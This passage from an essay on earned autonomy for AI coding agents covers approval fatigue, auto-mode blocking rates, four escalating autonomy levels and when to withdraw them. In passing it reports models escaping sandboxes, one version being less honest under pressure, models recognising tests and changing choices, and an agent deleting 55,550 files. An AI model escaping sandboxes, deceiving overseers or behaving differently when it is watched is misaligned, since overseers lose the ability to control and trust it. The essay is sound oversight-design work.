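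Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. These results come from Anthropic's test of its own product. The testers weren't risking their own code, so engineers responsible for a real database would probably be more careful. Even so, the testers' decline over a session is a good reason to limit how many approval requests each person receives.

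The number of requests depends heavily on the number of false blocks. In the example at the start of this section, 10,000 proposals led to 640 blocks. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 21 hours and finds at most 150 violations. With auto mode's error rates, there would be about 205 blocks, including 166 violations, and reviewing them would take about seven hours.

What the person has to approve also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people engage with plans. A team could therefore ask for one approval of a plan that lists the operation, how to undo it, the targets and how many there are, and have the runtime block any call the plan doesn't cover.

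The runtime should store the approval in this exact form, because vague consent can easily seem to cover actions the user didn't intend. When auto mode missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

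Saved approvals can also be too broad. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command. Another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which has almost the same effect. Many users have given their agents wide autonomy to avoid interruptions, without first looking at how the agents behave.

### Widening autonomy by action type

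A more careful approach is to widen autonomy for one type of action at a time, after a record of good results. Partnership on AI says three factors should determine how strict an agent's controls are: the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Affordances matter here because a good record from an agent with a fixed set of tools is weak evidence of how an agent that chooses and combines its own tools or keeps a memory between sessions will behave.

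An action type should therefore be narrow, such as "mark up to 100 orphaned artifacts as deleted, in staging, with these tools". It can then move through four levels:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person approves each plan, and the runtime holds the agent to it.
3. The runtime stages the actions by itself, and a person reviews a random sample before they become final.
4. The agent proceeds whenever the checks pass, and a person audits a sample afterwards.

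An action counts towards the agent's record only if somebody has confirmed its effect, because a silent failure looks like a success. When a gate correctly blocks an action, the block counts against the agent even though it prevented any harm. If the gate catches 75% of violations, about one gets through for every three it catches, so an agent with 30 correct blocks and no known damage has probably committed about ten violations that nobody has found.

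If 300 confirmed actions produce no violations, the violation rate is probably below about 1%, by the rule of three. If a violation costs $50 to undo, the expected cost is at most about 50 cents per action, which is less than two minutes of somebody's time. The agent can then move up a level.

### Withdrawing it again

A track record describes one model in one system, so it loses much of its value when either changes. If a violation reaches production, that action type should go back to individual approval, along with any other type that relies on the same faulty check or data. The count should restart after the repair. For low-stakes, reversible actions, a team may prefer to set an acceptable failure rate, since a single mistake in thousands of actions is unsurprising.

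A change to the surrounding software can matter as much as a failure. In CAVE-Bench, Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding program. MiniMax-M3's rate fell from 41.7% to 32.7% with the same switch. A team can't assume that a model's record will hold with new tools, or predict whether its behavior will get better or worse.

A new version of a model may behave differently too. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. A team that had restricted an earlier Mythos model would have good reason to test the newer one and perhaps give it more freedom.

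A newer version can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In AgentAbstain, DeepSeek V3.2 handled both tasks correctly in 41.4% of pairs, and its successor, V4 Pro, did so in 36.9%. If a provider can replace a model without changing its name, the team should use a fixed version where one is available, so it can decide when to retest.

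Good test results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, they found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse. A record from real work under close supervision is therefore more useful than one from tests alone.

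The new model doesn't have to repeat the whole process at the old pace. It can first propose actions alongside the current model, without carrying them out, while the runtime records which proposals fail the checks. The team can also rerun the planted violations from earlier measurements. If both go well, the new model can start at the second level instead of the first.

### Rare disasters

The main objection to earned autonomy is that a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The coding agent had completed ten tasks without trouble before its script deleted 55,550 files in September. Ten clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. If an irreversible mistake costs $100,000 and the team wants to keep the expected loss below $1 per action, it has to show that fewer than one action in 100,000 goes wrong. By the rule of three, that requires about 300,000 clean actions.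 At 50 a day, this would take more than 16 years, and the model and the system would change many times before then.

Even a long record covers only conditions that have occurred. Summer Yue's agent worked for weeks in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to push her instruction out of the agent's context. A disaster is also likely to come from an unusual combination of events, so the record may contain nothing similar.

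The case for earned autonomy is that without it, people rarely review every action carefully. The testers' results suggest that people who have to approve thousands of harmless actions are less likely to notice the dangerous one. When actions are reversible, mistakes do little lasting harm and a few hundred results are informative, so letting the agent proceed leaves people more attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

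A clean record can be enough to remove human approval for reversible actions, but it shouldn't be for irreversible ones. For those, a team can instead limit the damage the agent can do without approval. For example, an agent that pays suppliers could make payments of up to $200 each without approval, up to a total of $1,000 a day. If the runtime enforces these limits, a day of wrong payments costs at most $1,000, even if the team has badly misjudged how often the agent makes mistakes.
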